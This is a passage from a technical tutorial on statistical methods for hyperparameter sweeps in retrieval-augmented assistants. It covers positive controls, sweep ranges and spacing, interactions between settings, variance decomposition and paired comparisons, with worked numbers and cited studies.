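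To check for this, the team can read about 50 answers that the grader marked wrong in each extreme arm and count how many are right. A high count in both arms means grading errors are reducing the room for scores to show an effect. A large difference between the arms means the measured effect comes partly from the grading rule.

A grader can also apply its scoring rule correctly and still miss a change that the rule doesn't cover. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a standard way of grading translations detects consistency across a document. Professional translators graded coherent documents, each from a single translation system, and scrambled ones that combined passages from several systems. The graders saw the whole document but scored it passage by passage. The coherent documents averaged 86.1 out of 100 and the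 scrambled ones 86.9, and the scores were equivalent within the 3-point margin the researchers had set. Fourteen automatic metrics also showed no meaningful difference.

The scrambling was easy to notice, however. In a separate check, Kim and colleagues showed raters 102 pairs of passages and asked which one read like the work of a single consistent translator. They chose the coherent passage 87.3% of the time. The scores were therefore flat even though readers can perceive the difference, and grading more documents in the same way would have made the result more precise but no more informative. The study covers one language pair and one kind of incoherence, so other grading schemes may do better.

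Similarly, right-or-wrong grading of the retrieval assistant can't show whether a larger k makes answers longer or leads the model to cite the wrong document. If the team cares about those effects, it has to score them directly.

### Running a positive control

A pilot shows that some questions can respond. To find out whether the whole evaluation would detect an effect, the team needs a positive control, like those used in drug trials. If patients on a new drug do no better than patients on a placebo, the drug may not work, or the trial may have been unable to show that any drug works, because most patients recovered on their own or forgot to take their pills. To tell which, the trial can include a third group that takes a drug already known to work. If the known drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, the trial provides evidence against the new drug. If neither beats the placebo,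 the trial shows very little.

Drug regulators call this ability to tell treatments apart "assay sensitivity". The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) applies the idea to trials in which a new drug does about as well as an established one. Both drugs may have worked, or neither may have, so the trial must have been able to distinguish effective treatments from less effective or ineffective ones before the result counts as evidence that the new drug works. Similarly, an evaluation must have been able to detect a hyperparameter's effect before a flat response curve counts as evidence that the hyperparameter doesn't matter.

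A good control for a sweep changes the score in a known direction, by an amount close to the margin. The team runs it through the same model, grader and analysis as the other arms, and decides in advance what counts as detecting the change. For the retrieval assistant, the team could replace the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones on a random 25 of the 500 questions (5%). Suppose a pilot found that the assistant answers 70% of questions correctly with the right passages and 10% with irrelevant ones. The replacement should then reduce the number of correct answers by 25 × 0.6 = 15, or 3 points. This control would suit a margin of 3 points, because the evaluation has to be able to detect an effect of that size.

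One run of this control may be inconclusive. If rerunning the baseline changes the result on 4% of questions, about 19 of the 475 untouched questions will change by chance, and about 16 of the swapped ones will change too. The standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of the total number of changed results, about 35, which gives about 6 answers, or 1.2 points. The 95% interval then extends about 2.3 points on either side of the estimate, and one run will detect an expected drop of 3 points only about seven times in ten.

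The team can estimate this rate from its own data. It runs the assistant once with irrelevant passages on all 500 questions and runs the unchanged baseline a second time, for 1,000 answers in total. A short program then builds thousands of artificial control arms, each with 25 randomly chosen answers from the first run and 475 from the second, and compares each arm with the original baseline run. The share of arms in which the analysis finds the drop is only a rough estimate of the evaluation's sensitivity, because every arm reuses the same answers. If the share is too low, the team needs more questions or more runs before it starts the sweep.

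### Studies with and without a control

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) included a control of nearly the ideal size. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, and a router picks a few of them for each piece of text. The researchers trained models with five variants of one kind of router to test whether the router's arrangement matters. Their score was the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and their equivalence margin was 0.03. The largest difference between any two variants was 0.023, and all ten pairs passed the equivalence test. A standard linear router, with more than five times as many routing parameters, beat the best of the five by 0.033, and the analysis clearly detected that difference (p < 0.001). The researchers call this comparison a "negative" control because they wanted the equivalence test to fail, but it serves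 as a positive control here.

One weakness in this evidence is that the linear router was trained only once. The p-value accounts for variation in the choice of test text but not for random variation between training runs. Two training runs of one of the five variants differed by 0.013, so that variation alone probably doesn't explain the 0.033 difference.

The same router also shows why each score needs its own control. The linear router had an advantage in loss, but not on three question-answering benchmarks. All the models were close to guessing on these, with about 25% on HellaSwag, which has four options per question, and about 50% on WinoGrande, which has two. There were some differences in the benchmark scores, and the variant with the best loss did worse than two others on two of the three. But since the linear router's advantage in loss didn't appear in these scores, equal benchmark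 scores would be weak evidence that the routers are equally good.

Panossian (2026) reports a null result in *Does the way we write a theory change the program* and acknowledges that the study had no such control. The study gave two language models the same theories, written either as connected prose or as labelled instructions, and asked them to turn each theory into a program. Panossian expected the labelled format to make the two models' programs behave more alike. The study measured this with a score that has a maximum of 2 and is positive when the labelled format brings the programs closer together, and required a score of at least 0.15. In the first of two stages, which changed one program input at a time, the score was 0.03 in one version of the analysis and −0.04 in the other.

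Panossian ruled out two faults in the measurement but notes that, without a positive control, nobody knows how small an effect the study could have found. Headroom may be a problem, because between 68% and 96% of the measured responses for each program output were exactly zero, meaning the programs mostly didn't react to changes in their inputs. The second stage, which changed two inputs together, scored 0.52 in one version of the analysis, so the method can detect something. But it scored only 0.07 in the other version, and the two stages used different tests, so the second stage can't serve as a positive control for the first. One possible control would have been to give both models some of the equations, which should make their programs more alike. The number of equations given would set the size of the effect.

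### When the control itself fails

If the evaluation doesn't detect the control's effect, it may be insensitive, or the control may not have had the effect the researchers expected. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a case of the second kind. It studied features, which are patterns in a language model's internal activity that researchers try to match with concepts. The study removed one feature at a time and tested whether the model got worse at predicting the matching concept in particular. The test found this effect for 45% of 405 features, against 0.5% of comparison features matched to other concepts. The other 55% might have had no such effect, or the test might have missed it.

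To check the test's sensitivity, the researchers built artificial features that should strongly influence a chosen concept, then removed them as a control. In the two setups with a smaller model, the controls worked as intended and the test detected 90% of them. It supported only 40% of the real features there, so poor sensitivity is unlikely to explain most of the failures, unless real features are much harder to detect than artificial ones. In the two setups with a larger model, removing the artificial features often had the wrong relative effect, so these controls could not show whether the test was sensitive. The test still supported 42% and 58% of the real features in those setups, which suggests that the problem was with the controls.

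A positive control therefore needs a check that it took effect, just as the setting does. For the retrieval assistant, the team should confirm that the irrelevant passages reached the prompt and that accuracy on the swapped questions fell to about 10%. If the model had learned many of the answers in training, it could answer without the right passages. The control's effect would then be much smaller than 3 points, and failing to detect it would not show whether the evaluation can detect a 3-point effect.

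### What a large control can prove

Many evaluators use a dramatic control, such as switching retrieval off. If that lowers the score by 60 points, detecting the drop is little evidence that the evaluation would detect a drop of 3 points. A large control is still worth running first, because it takes little effort and catches faults that would hide any effect, such as a grader that rejects every answer or a cache that returns old ones. To learn about small effects, the team needs smaller controls. It can swap the retrieved passages on 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5% of the questions, which should lower the score by 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 points. The smallest drop that the analysis reliably detects shows how sensitive the evaluation is to this kind of change.

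Even a control of the right size may be easier to detect than the setting's effect. Swapping passages ruins a few questions and leaves the rest alone, whereas a larger k may help some questions and harm others. In the example above, the control produced about 35 discordant questions and a net loss of 15. Suppose that k = 16 loses 60 questions and gains 45. The net loss is still 15, but with 105 discordant questions the standard error rises from about 6 answers to about 10. The loss is then only one and a half standard errors from zero, and the analysis would usually miss it. Detecting the control doesn't rule out such a loss, so the team still needs the interval around the difference between k = 16 and the baseline, which widens as discordance rises.

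## Laying out the sweep: range, spacing and other settings

The team now knows that k reaches the retriever and how small a drop its evaluation can detect. It still has to choose which values of k to run and what to do with the assistant's other settings while k varies. Both choices limit what a flat curve can show.

### How far the range should go

The range should cover every value that an operator might reasonably choose, plus at least one that the team expects to lower the score. Retrieval depth can lower the score at both ends, because the model may miss evidence at k = 1 and be distracted by extra text at a very high k. If the score falls at the extremes but stays flat between them, a broken setting or an unresponsive question set can't explain the flat part, because the same sweep shows that the setting can change the score.

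*Fine-tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills* tested the same four values of k on an online shopping task as on its household task, where the agent did worse only at k = 9. On the shopping task, the success rate stayed between 40% and 43.5%, but the benchmark's graded score fell from 67.1 at k = 3 to 61.1 at k = 9.

A value that harms one system can help another. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found that answers got worse beyond three retrieved passages. *LIR³AG* (2025) tested questions that combine facts from several documents, and found that increasing the number of passages (k) from 1 to 10 raised the F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, from 0.597 to 0.707. A team therefore can't copy its range from another paper and should use its pilot to find where answers start getting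 worse. If k = 16 does no harm, it can try 32 and 64.

About 100 of the 500 questions are enough to detect a large drop at the harmful value. The team can still call the hyperparameter inert despite that drop, as long as they state the range where this holds. For example, "No difference that matters between 2 and 8, and a loss of 12 points at 64" is a useful finding.

*A scientific approach to improving model performance*, part of Google's guide to tuning neural networks, recommends checking after a sweep whether the best result lies near the edge of the range. If it does, the range is probably too narrow. For example, in *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Klein and Hutter (2019) trained a small neural network with every combination of nine settings, 62,208 in all, on each of four datasets. The best learning rate (the size of the steps in training)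 was 0.0005 on all four. This was the smallest value in the grid, so a smaller one might have done better.

This check is less informative on a flat curve. If five values are equally good, chance will put the best score at one end of the range two times in five. With many runs, evaluators can use a more reliable version from *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026). Omi and colleagues trained programs to control robots and play games from recorded examples. They measured the share of runs with at least one setting within 5% of the edge of its range, both among the best tenth of runs and among all runs. The two shares were nearly equal for most of the training methods. The share among the best runs exceeded the overall share most for CQL (83.3% against 78.5%), which may mean that its ranges were slightly too narrow.

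### Spacing and the number of values

The values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, because each is double the one before. This spacing suits settings for which ratios matter more than differences. Going from one passage to two doubles the evidence, while going from 15 to 16 hardly changes the prompt. Evenly spaced values such as 1, 5, 9, 12 and 16 would spend most of the runs at the high end and leave a gap between 1 and 5, where retrieval depth often matters most. For n values between a lowest value L and a highest value H, each value is the previous one multiplied by

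(H / L)^(1 / (n − 1))

Four token limits from 256 to 16,384 should be spaced by a factor of 4, giving 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384. This logarithmic spacing also suits learning rates and batch sizes. Equal steps are better for proportions and for most temperature ranges, though scores can stay flat across most of a temperature range and then collapse, so the sweep should include extra values near the top. A logarithmic scale can't include zero, so a team that wants to know what happens without retrieval should add that as a separate arm.

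A sweep needs at least three values to reveal a peak, because two can show only a rise, a fall or no change. Even then, the peak may fall between the tested values. In the *Systems-Level Analysis*, the share of exactly correct answers was 45.5% with k = 2 passages, 48.1% with 3, 40.8% with 4 and 36.7% with 5. A team that tested only 2 and 3 would have favoured using more passages, while a team that tested only 2 and 4 would have favoured using fewer.

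The number of answers a sweep needs is the number of values times the number of questions times the number of runs per value. With 2,500 answers and one run per value, the team can test five values on 500 questions or three values on 833, and the second option makes each interval about 23% narrower. Testing more values also raises the risk of a false alarm. Four separate comparisons with the baseline, each with a 5% risk, have a combined risk of up to about 19%, which is why "Computing the paired bootstrap interval" describes a test of the whole curve at once. Five values are a reasonable compromise for a first sweep. If something odd appears between two of them, the team can add a value there, but it should confirm the finding with new runs.

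### When another setting reverses the effect

Suppose that the team is also considering a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the retriever's candidates before the best k go into the prompt. It runs k = 4 and k = 16 with and without one, and gets these accuracies, in per cent:

| | k = 4 | k = 16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a reranker | 66 | 70 | 68 |
| With a reranker | 74 | 70 | 72 |
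| Average | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Without the reranker, a larger k helps, perhaps because the right passage often ranks below fourth. With the reranker, a larger k hurts, because the right passage is usually among the first four and the other twelve only distract the model. The effect of k averages zero across the two rows, although k moves the score by 4 points in each. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one setting depends on the value of another.

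A team that starts at k = 4 without a reranker and changes one setting at a time will gain 4 points from raising k to 16 and 8 points from adding the reranker. If it assumes these gains add up, it will expect 78% from both changes but get 70%, which is worse than adding the reranker alone. A team that averages over both rows will conclude that k doesn't matter. Both teams draw the wrong conclusion from correct evaluations. A claim that k is inert therefore applies only at stated values of the other settings.

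Milder interactions occur in real systems. In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) tested every combination of three embedding models and two language models on 100 questions about criminal law. The embedding models find relevant passages by comparing numerical representations of texts. One score was groundedness, the share of answers that the retrieved passages support. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.2 lowered groundedness by 9 points with one embedding model and 10 with another. With the third, Kanon 2 Embedder, it raised groundedness by 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The average change, a loss of 5.7 points, describes none of the three results well. Butler and Butler founded the company that makes Kanon 2, which is a reason to want a replication, although they disclose this connection and have released their data.

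One hundred questions are too few to establish Butler and Butler's conclusion that the two components' gains in correctness simply add up. They found that the same replacement changed correctness by −1, −2 and −2 points, and the test for an interaction was far from significant (p = 0.96). But for groundedness, the differences between the replacement's effects had standard errors of 5 to 6 points. If those for correctness were similar, the test could have missed an interaction of several points.

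Skipping some combinations of settings also makes results harder to interpret. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations* (2025) varied passage length and the number of passages retrieved (k). Accuracy stayed between 57% and 59% except for long passages at k = 3, where it was 54%. With long passages at k = 5 it was 58%, but that run also used a different type of search index, so the difference could come from k, the index or both. The paper suggests that three long passages provide too little evidence, but this is doubtful because three short passages contain less text and scored 57%.

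Interactions are also harder to measure than average effects. In the reranker example, the average effect is the mean of two differences (+4 and −4), and the interaction is the gap between them. If the two differences have independent errors of equal size, the standard error of the gap is twice that of the mean. The team would need four times as many questions to measure the gap as precisely as the mean.

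### Four ways to lay out the runs

Suppose the team wants to test five values of k, four passage lengths, and the reranker on or off. The number of runs they need depends on the design.

| Design | Combinations | Answers on 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| One setting at a time, from the baseline | 9 | 4,500 |
| Full grid | 40 | 20,000 |
| Random search with 20 draws | 20 | 10,000 |
| Factorial, two values per setting | 8 | 4,000 |
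| Half of that factorial | 4 | 2,000 |

Changing one setting at a time is easy to explain and shows what happens if an operator changes only k, but it can't reveal interactions. Adding one arm with every change made shows whether the effects are additive. If they aren't, the team still can't tell which settings interact. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) used this design. It modified the policy an agent reads, its tool descriptions and its tools' error messages, first separately and then all together. The effects were not additive, and the paper acknowledges that these four arms can't identify the interactions responsible.

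A full grid runs every combination, so it reveals every interaction among the chosen values. The *Systems-Level Analysis* crossed four passage lengths, four values of k and a reranker on or off, for 32 runs on the same 500 questions. Its average for each value of k covers eight runs and 4,000 answers. But each new setting multiplies the number of runs, and six settings with five values each would need 15,625.

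In a random search, the evaluator draws a value for every setting at random, runs that combination and repeats. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) compares this with a grid search for 60 runs and six settings. The grid covers only about two values per setting, because 60^(1/6) ≈ 2, while the random search covers 60 different values of each. If only two of the six settings matter, the grid keeps repeating the same few values of those two, but the random search tries new ones in every run. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) adds that an evaluator can extend a random search at any time, whereas refining a grid is more complicated.

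*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) includes a simple model of how many draws random search needs, and credits the case for random search to Bergstra and Bengio (2012). Suppose that m settings matter and that half the range of each is good. A single draw then has a (1/2)^m probability of being good on all m settings. For a 95% chance of at least one such draw, the evaluator needs 11 draws if two settings matter and 95 if five do, however many irrelevant settings there are.

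The argument for random search is about finding a good configuration, but the team wants to know whether k has an effect. In a random search, each value of k appears once, alongside different values of everything else. To estimate the effect of k from 60 runs, the team could compare the 30 runs with the lowest k and the 30 with the highest. If the other settings spread the scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, that difference has a standard error of 1.3 points, even without noise from the questions. Random search is therefore a poor way to show that a setting's effect is negligible, though it is good for finding which of many settings deserve a proper test.

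A factorial design with two values per setting needs fewer runs than a grid and still reveals interactions. Every run contributes to the estimate for every setting, because each setting takes its low value in half the runs and its high value in the other half. The design can miss a peak between the two values, so the team should combine it with a finer sweep of k.

To reduce the number of runs further, the team can test only a balanced selection of the combinations, called a fractional factorial. The drawback is aliasing, which means that the team can't separate certain effects using only the selected runs. For example, the four-run design in the last row of the table uses these combinations: k = 16 with short passages and no reranker, k = 16 with long passages and a reranker, k = 4 with short passages and a reranker, and k = 4 with long passages and no reranker. The only run that combines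 long passages with a reranker has k = 16, so if the reranker works especially well on long passages, that benefit will look like a benefit of k = 16. Repeating the four runs would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't separate the two effects.

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used a larger design that separates single effects from pairwise interactions. The study tested five published improvements to a small language model, running 16 of the 32 possible combinations with two seeds each. Single effects could still be mixed with four-way interactions, and pairwise effects with three-way interactions, but researchers usually hope these higher-order interactions are small. One improvement, a gate on the attention layers, reduced the loss by 0.019 when added alone to the plain model. Averaged over the 16 combinations, it increased the loss by 0.0018, well within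 the noise. Sengupta points out that this doesn't justify removing the gate from the model with all five improvements, since the study didn't test the other four together without the gate.

### Dividing the variation among settings

With more than two or three settings, tables of averages become hard to read. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) summarises the results by dividing the variance of the scores among the settings and their interactions. It starts from the marginal mean of each value, the average score over all combinations that contain that value. In the example with the reranker, the marginal mean is 70 for both values of k, 68 with the reranker off and 72 with it on.

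The main-effect share of a setting is the variance of its marginal means divided by the variance of all the scores. The four scores, 66, 70, 74 and 70, have a mean of 70 and a variance of (16 + 0 + 16 + 0) / 4 = 8. The marginal means for k are equal, so its share is 0%. The marginal means for the reranker have a variance of (4 + 4) / 2 = 4, so its share is 4 / 8 = 50%.

The interaction share is the fraction of the variance that the main effects don't explain. If we predict each score by adding the two main effects to the overall mean, we get 68 for both cells without the reranker and 72 for both cells with it. The prediction errors are −2, +2, +2 and −2, with a variance of 4, so the interaction between k and the reranker explains the other 50%. A setting's total effect is its main-effect share plus the shares of all interactions involving it, which gives 50% for k and 100% for the reranker.

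The total effect is the relevant number for a claim that a setting is inert, because with noise-free scores, a total effect of zero would mean that k changed nothing in any tested combination. A main-effect share of zero means only that the effects of k cancel on average.

Klein and Hutter could compute these shares directly because they had run the full grid. More often, researchers have results for only some combinations. They then usually train a random forest (a predictor that averages many decision trees) on those results and divide up the variance of its predictions, as van Rijn and Hutter (2018) explain in *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets*. The shares then also depend on how well the forest predicts.

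### What the shares leave out

A setting's share of the variance doesn't show how many points the setting changes the score by, so it can't be compared with a margin in points. Suppose that 2 of 100 configurations are broken and score zero, while the others score 68 with one value of a setting and 72 with the other. The total variance is about 100, of which the two broken configurations cause 96. The setting's share is only about 4%, but changing it shifts the score of every working configuration by 4 points, more than the team's margin of 3. Conversely, a setting can account for 90% of the variance when all the scores lie within half a point of each other.

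Klein and Hutter ran into the first problem. The learning rate had the largest share, but all the shares were very small because a few combinations of settings had enormous errors. When they repeated the analysis on only the best 10% and the best 1% of configurations, other settings became important too.

Noise distorts the shares as well. If the team runs each combination once, random variation adds to the total variance and mostly looks like interactions. A large share also doesn't always mean the setting needs tuning. Van Rijn and Hutter note that a setting can cause a lot of variance on many datasets while the same value is best on nearly all of them. Operators can then leave it at that value.

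Watanabe, Bansal and Hutter (2023), in *PED-ANOVA*, developed a way to measure importance among good configurations only. The user picks two cut-offs, such as the best 10% and the best 1% of runs. For each setting, the method compares how its values are distributed in the two groups. If the best 1% have the same mix of values as the best 10%, the setting doesn't help to explain what separates excellent runs from good ones. The method measures the difference between the two mixes with a quantity called the Pearson divergence:

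D = average over the good runs of (p / q − 1)²

Here q is the share of good runs with a given value, and p is the share of the very best runs with it. Suppose k = 4 and k = 16 each account for half of the 100 good runs, and 8 of the 10 best runs have k = 4. Then p / q is 1.6 for k = 4 and 0.4 for k = 16, and D is 0.36. If the 10 best runs were split evenly between the two values, D would be zero. Watanabe and colleagues turn D into a variance by multiplying it by the square of the ratio between the two cut-offs. This factor is the same for every setting, so it doesn't affect their order.

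In a purpose-built test function, the setting that mattered most over the whole range mattered least in the central region around the best point. The calculation is fast, but it records only whether a run belongs to the top group, so it can't show how many points a setting changes the score by. Small groups are also unreliable. Even when a setting has no effect, ten runs will still split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about one time in ten.

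Another difficulty is that total effects can add up to more than 100%, because they count each interaction once for every setting involved. *Which Hyperparameters Matter?* (Aung, Shin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing the interactions with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among players. The rule adds the settings in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. In our example, k explains 0% of the variance if it is added first and an additional 50% if it is added after the reranker, so its Shapley share is 25%.

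| Measure | k | Reranker | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main-effect share | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Total effect | 50% | 100% | 150% |
| Shapley share | 25% | 75% | 100% |

Aung and colleagues call a setting non-influential if its share falls below a threshold for every objective, such as accuracy and training time. The user chooses the threshold, and Aung and colleagues don't claim theirs is the best. In their three applications, they tried only two or three values per setting and trained each combination once. Their program then drew 10,000 samples from each table of a few hundred results, but these samples can't make up for the lack of repeated training runs. The method ranks the settings, but a share below the threshold can't replace an interval that lies inside a margin.

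### Sensitivity around the default

All of these measures average over many configurations, most of which nobody would use. An operator with a working system usually wants to know what happens if one setting changes from its default while the rest stay fixed. Klein and Hutter also measured this local sensitivity, by taking the best configuration for one dataset and changing one setting at a time.

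| Change to the best configuration | Increase in test error |
|---|---|
| Batch size from 8 to 16 | 0.4% |
| Learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.001 | 0.7% |
| Second layer from 512 units to 256 | 2.3% |
| Dropout in the first layer from 0 to 0.3 | 7.1% |
| Activation function of the first layer from ReLU to tanh | 39.9% |

The learning rate was the most important setting over the whole grid, yet doubling it from the best value had almost no effect. Both results can be true because the grid included learning rates up to 200 times the best one. A bad learning rate can ruin a new system, but someone who already has the best configuration doesn't need to worry about small changes.

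Local sensitivity can also mislead, because the result depends on the starting point. Van Rijn and Hutter considered measuring a setting's importance by fixing it and seeing how well a search over the other settings could do. In preliminary experiments, important settings sometimes looked unimportant because the fixed value happened to be a good one, so they repeated the search with the setting fixed at ten values across its range.

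For the retrieval assistant, the team should start with a local sweep of k around the present configuration, since that is what its users have. It should then repeat the comparison of k = 4 and k = 16 under the one or two changes it is most likely to make, such as adding a reranker or switching models. Functional ANOVA is worthwhile when the team has many settings and doesn't know which to examine first.

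### Which settings to retune for each arm

A sweep can hold the other settings fixed or tune them separately in each arm. Google's guide names three roles for hyperparameters. A scientific hyperparameter is the one whose effect the experiment measures. A nuisance hyperparameter is one that the experimenter has to tune in every arm to make the comparison fair. A fixed hyperparameter keeps one value throughout, and the conclusion may not hold at other values. A setting's role depends on the experiment, so the same setting can be scientific in one study and fixed in another.

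The argument for retuning is fairness. Google gives the example of testing whether deeper neural networks do better. The best learning rate usually depends on depth, so a comparison at a single learning rate favours whichever depth it suits. Omi and colleagues found that tuning can change which method wins. Over 49 datasets, the method BCQ did better than IQL with settings based on published recommendations, but IQL did better after tuning.

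The first argument for holding settings fixed is that tuning them takes resources. Google acknowledges that the more settings the team tries to tune, the greater the risk that it tunes some arms badly and still draws the wrong conclusion. It advises fixing a setting when the resulting caveat is less of a burden than the tuning, and being most reluctant to do so when the setting interacts strongly with the one under study. Sengupta compromised by choosing a separate learning rate for each of two optimisers (the procedures that update a model in training) but not for each architecture.

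The second argument is that retuning changes what the sweep measures. With everything else fixed, the sweep measures what happens when an operator changes only k, while with retuning it measures how good the assistant can be at each k. The retuned curve is often flatter because the other settings make up for a poor k, so publishing it as proof that k doesn't matter would mislead operators who don't retune.

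A sweep of retrieval depth, k, needs to account for limits that interfere with it, such as a cap on input length. The *Systems-Level Analysis* held the space for retrieved text at about 452 tokens, and its model cut off any input beyond 512. The average input was 341 tokens at k = 3, 425 at k = 4 and 470 at k = 5. Accuracy fell at exactly the depths where the text was filling the available space, and the paper mentions truncation as a possible cause. Its curve shows the effect of retrieval depth under a tight limit, and accuracy might not fall with a model that accepts longer prompts.

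For the retrieval assistant, the team should hold the questions, the grader, the model version and the document index fixed. The space for retrieved text should be large enough for the biggest k. The prompt may need retuning, since instructions written for four passages may not suit sixteen. The team could try the same three prompts at every k and report two curves, one with the present prompt and one with the best prompt for each k. Google calls the second kind an isolation plot.

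The best of several scores is partly luck, so every arm must get the same number of tuning attempts. Suppose ten prompts are equally good and chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of about 1 point. The highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average. If the team tunes only the k = 16 arm, it will see an average gain of about that size over the baseline even if k has no effect. To remove the bias, the team can choose the prompts on one set of questions and measure the arms on another.

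Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the harm from skipping this separation. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and selected settings either on separate validation data or directly on the test data. Selecting on the test data inflated scores on every benchmark, but in 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The order of the models also hardly changed when all were tuned the same way. But those experiments compared whole models, with 30 attempts each. Two neighbouring values of k may differ by less than the inflation, so the team should still keep its tuning questions separate.

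### Dividing runs between values and seeds

The team has to decide how many runs should test new values and how many should repeat old ones. The largest body of evidence on this comes from Omi and colleagues, who compared variation across hyperparameter configurations with variation across seeds in 731 pairings of a training method with a dataset. Variation across configurations was larger in 92% of the pairings, and in 83% with outliers removed. Among the best quarter of configurations, however, the two kinds of variation were about the same size.

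The first result is a reason not to test just two values with many seeds each. More seeds make the comparison between those two values more precise, but they can't reveal a collapse at a third. Omi and colleagues suggest a practical budget of 25 to 50 configurations for tuning a training method. That number doesn't apply to a sweep of a single setting, because they varied up to a dozen settings at once over wide ranges. For the same reason, the 92% doesn't mean that any particular setting matters.

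They also found that one to three individual settings usually dominated, but which ones often changed from one dataset to the next. They measured each setting's influence by its rank correlation with the score, which is strong when the score rises or falls steadily as the setting increases. If the score peaks in the middle of a setting's range, the correlation could be near zero, so a low value isn't evidence that the setting has no effect.

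The second result matters more once the obviously bad values are gone. Among good configurations, a difference between two single runs may be due only to the seeds. Selection explains part of the similarity, since the best quarter of any set of scores is less spread out than the whole set. But a team comparing k = 4 with k = 8 is in the same position, so it needs repeats.

Repeated runs helped Sengupta distinguish more effects from noise. With one seed per combination, the analysis had as many unknowns as results, so Sengupta could not estimate the noise directly. Sengupta first estimated it from the spread of the effects, assuming that most of them were zero, and got a standard deviation of about 0.020 between runs. The repeated runs gave 0.0036. Only three of the five improvements stood out from the noise under the first estimate, but a fourth and several interactions also did under the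 second.

Repeating every arm equally is rarely the best way to use a limited number of runs. Suppose the team can run 20 passes through its 500 questions. It could use ten to test the five values of k with and without the reranker, and three more to repeat the baseline for an early estimate of the noise. It could use the last seven to rerun the baseline and any values whose results were close to the margin, and should compute the final differences from those seven runs alone.

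## Pairing the arms and sharing seeds

When two arms answer the same questions, the team can compare them question by question instead of by overall score. This requires no extra runs and usually makes the interval around the difference much narrower. The team can also give both arms the same random draws, which helps a lot in some systems and hardly at all in others.

### The variance of a difference

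Let X be the score of the k = 16 arm on a question and Y the score of the baseline (k = 4) on the same question, with averages μX and μY. The variance of X − Y is its average squared distance from its own average, μX − μY. Expanding that square gives

((X − μX) − (Y − μY))² = (X − μX)² + (Y − μY)² − 2(X − μX)(Y − μY)

and averaging each term over the questions gives

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

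The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is the average of the product (X − μX)(Y − μY). It is positive if the arms tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which they usually do because some questions are harder than others. If each arm answered its own random set of questions, the covariance would be zero and the two variances would add.

Suppose that the team runs both arms once, without a relevance cut-off, and gets these results:

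| | k = 4 right | k = 4 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 16 right | 320 | 33 | 353 |
| k = 16 wrong | 30 | 117 | 147 |
| Total | 350 | 150 | 500 |

The k = 16 arm scores 70.6% and the baseline 70.0%, a difference of +0.6 points. The arms disagree on 63 questions, a discordance rate of 12.6%.

The paired difference is +1 on 33 questions, −1 on 30 and 0 on the other 437. Its variance is the discordance rate minus the square of the average difference, or 0.126 − 0.006² ≈ 0.126. The standard error is √(0.126 / 500), or 1.59 points.

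If the team treats the arms as independent, it adds their variances, 0.706 × 0.294 + 0.700 × 0.300 = 0.418, and gets a standard error of √(0.418 / 500), or 2.89 points. This variance is larger than the paired variance because it omits the covariance between the arms. The covariance is the share of questions that both arms got right minus the product of their scores, 0.640 − 0.706 × 0.700 = 0.146. Subtracting it twice from 0.418 gives the paired variance, 0.126.

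The 95% interval runs from −2.5 to +3.7 points with pairing and from −5.1 to +6.3 without it. To get the narrower interval from two separate sets of questions, the team would need about 1,660 questions in each. The team should save every arm's score on every question, because it can't compute the paired interval from the two totals alone.

When the arms have equal variances, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to their correlation, which is 0.70 here. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this reduction "free" and recommends reporting the correlation with every comparison. Miller gives an example with a correlation of 0.5 and states the reduction as a third, but the example's figures (two variances of 1/12 and a covariance of 1/24) give a half.

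### What sharing a seed adds

Using the same questions removes the chance that one arm gets an easier set, but it doesn't remove random variation between runs. Miller splits each question's score into the system's average on that question over many runs and a random part that differs from run to run. With separate random draws, the random parts of the two arms are unrelated, so they add to each arm's variance but not to the covariance. If both arms use the same seed, the random parts may become positively correlated too, which would further reduce the variance of the difference between the arms.

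In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance*, Sharma (2025) measured this reduction in a simulated economy of 100 households, where a government learned a tax policy by trial and error. In the treatment arm, the government could also pay a universal basic income. Sharma trained both arms from the same 22 seeds, for a total of 44 runs. Each seed fixed the starting conditions, the economic shocks and the randomness in the learning.

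Sharma repeated this for three government objectives. The correlation between the arms ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 for GDP per head and from 0.68 to 0.96 for the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone owns the same amount. The effects of the basic income under one of the objectives, which combined GDP and equality, were:

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, treated as independent |
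|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of wealth | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Gini coefficient of income | −0.022 | −0.044 to −0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| GDP per head (hundred thousands) | −0.9 | −3.1 to 1.3 | −23.1 to 21.2 |
| Tax as a share of GDP | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |

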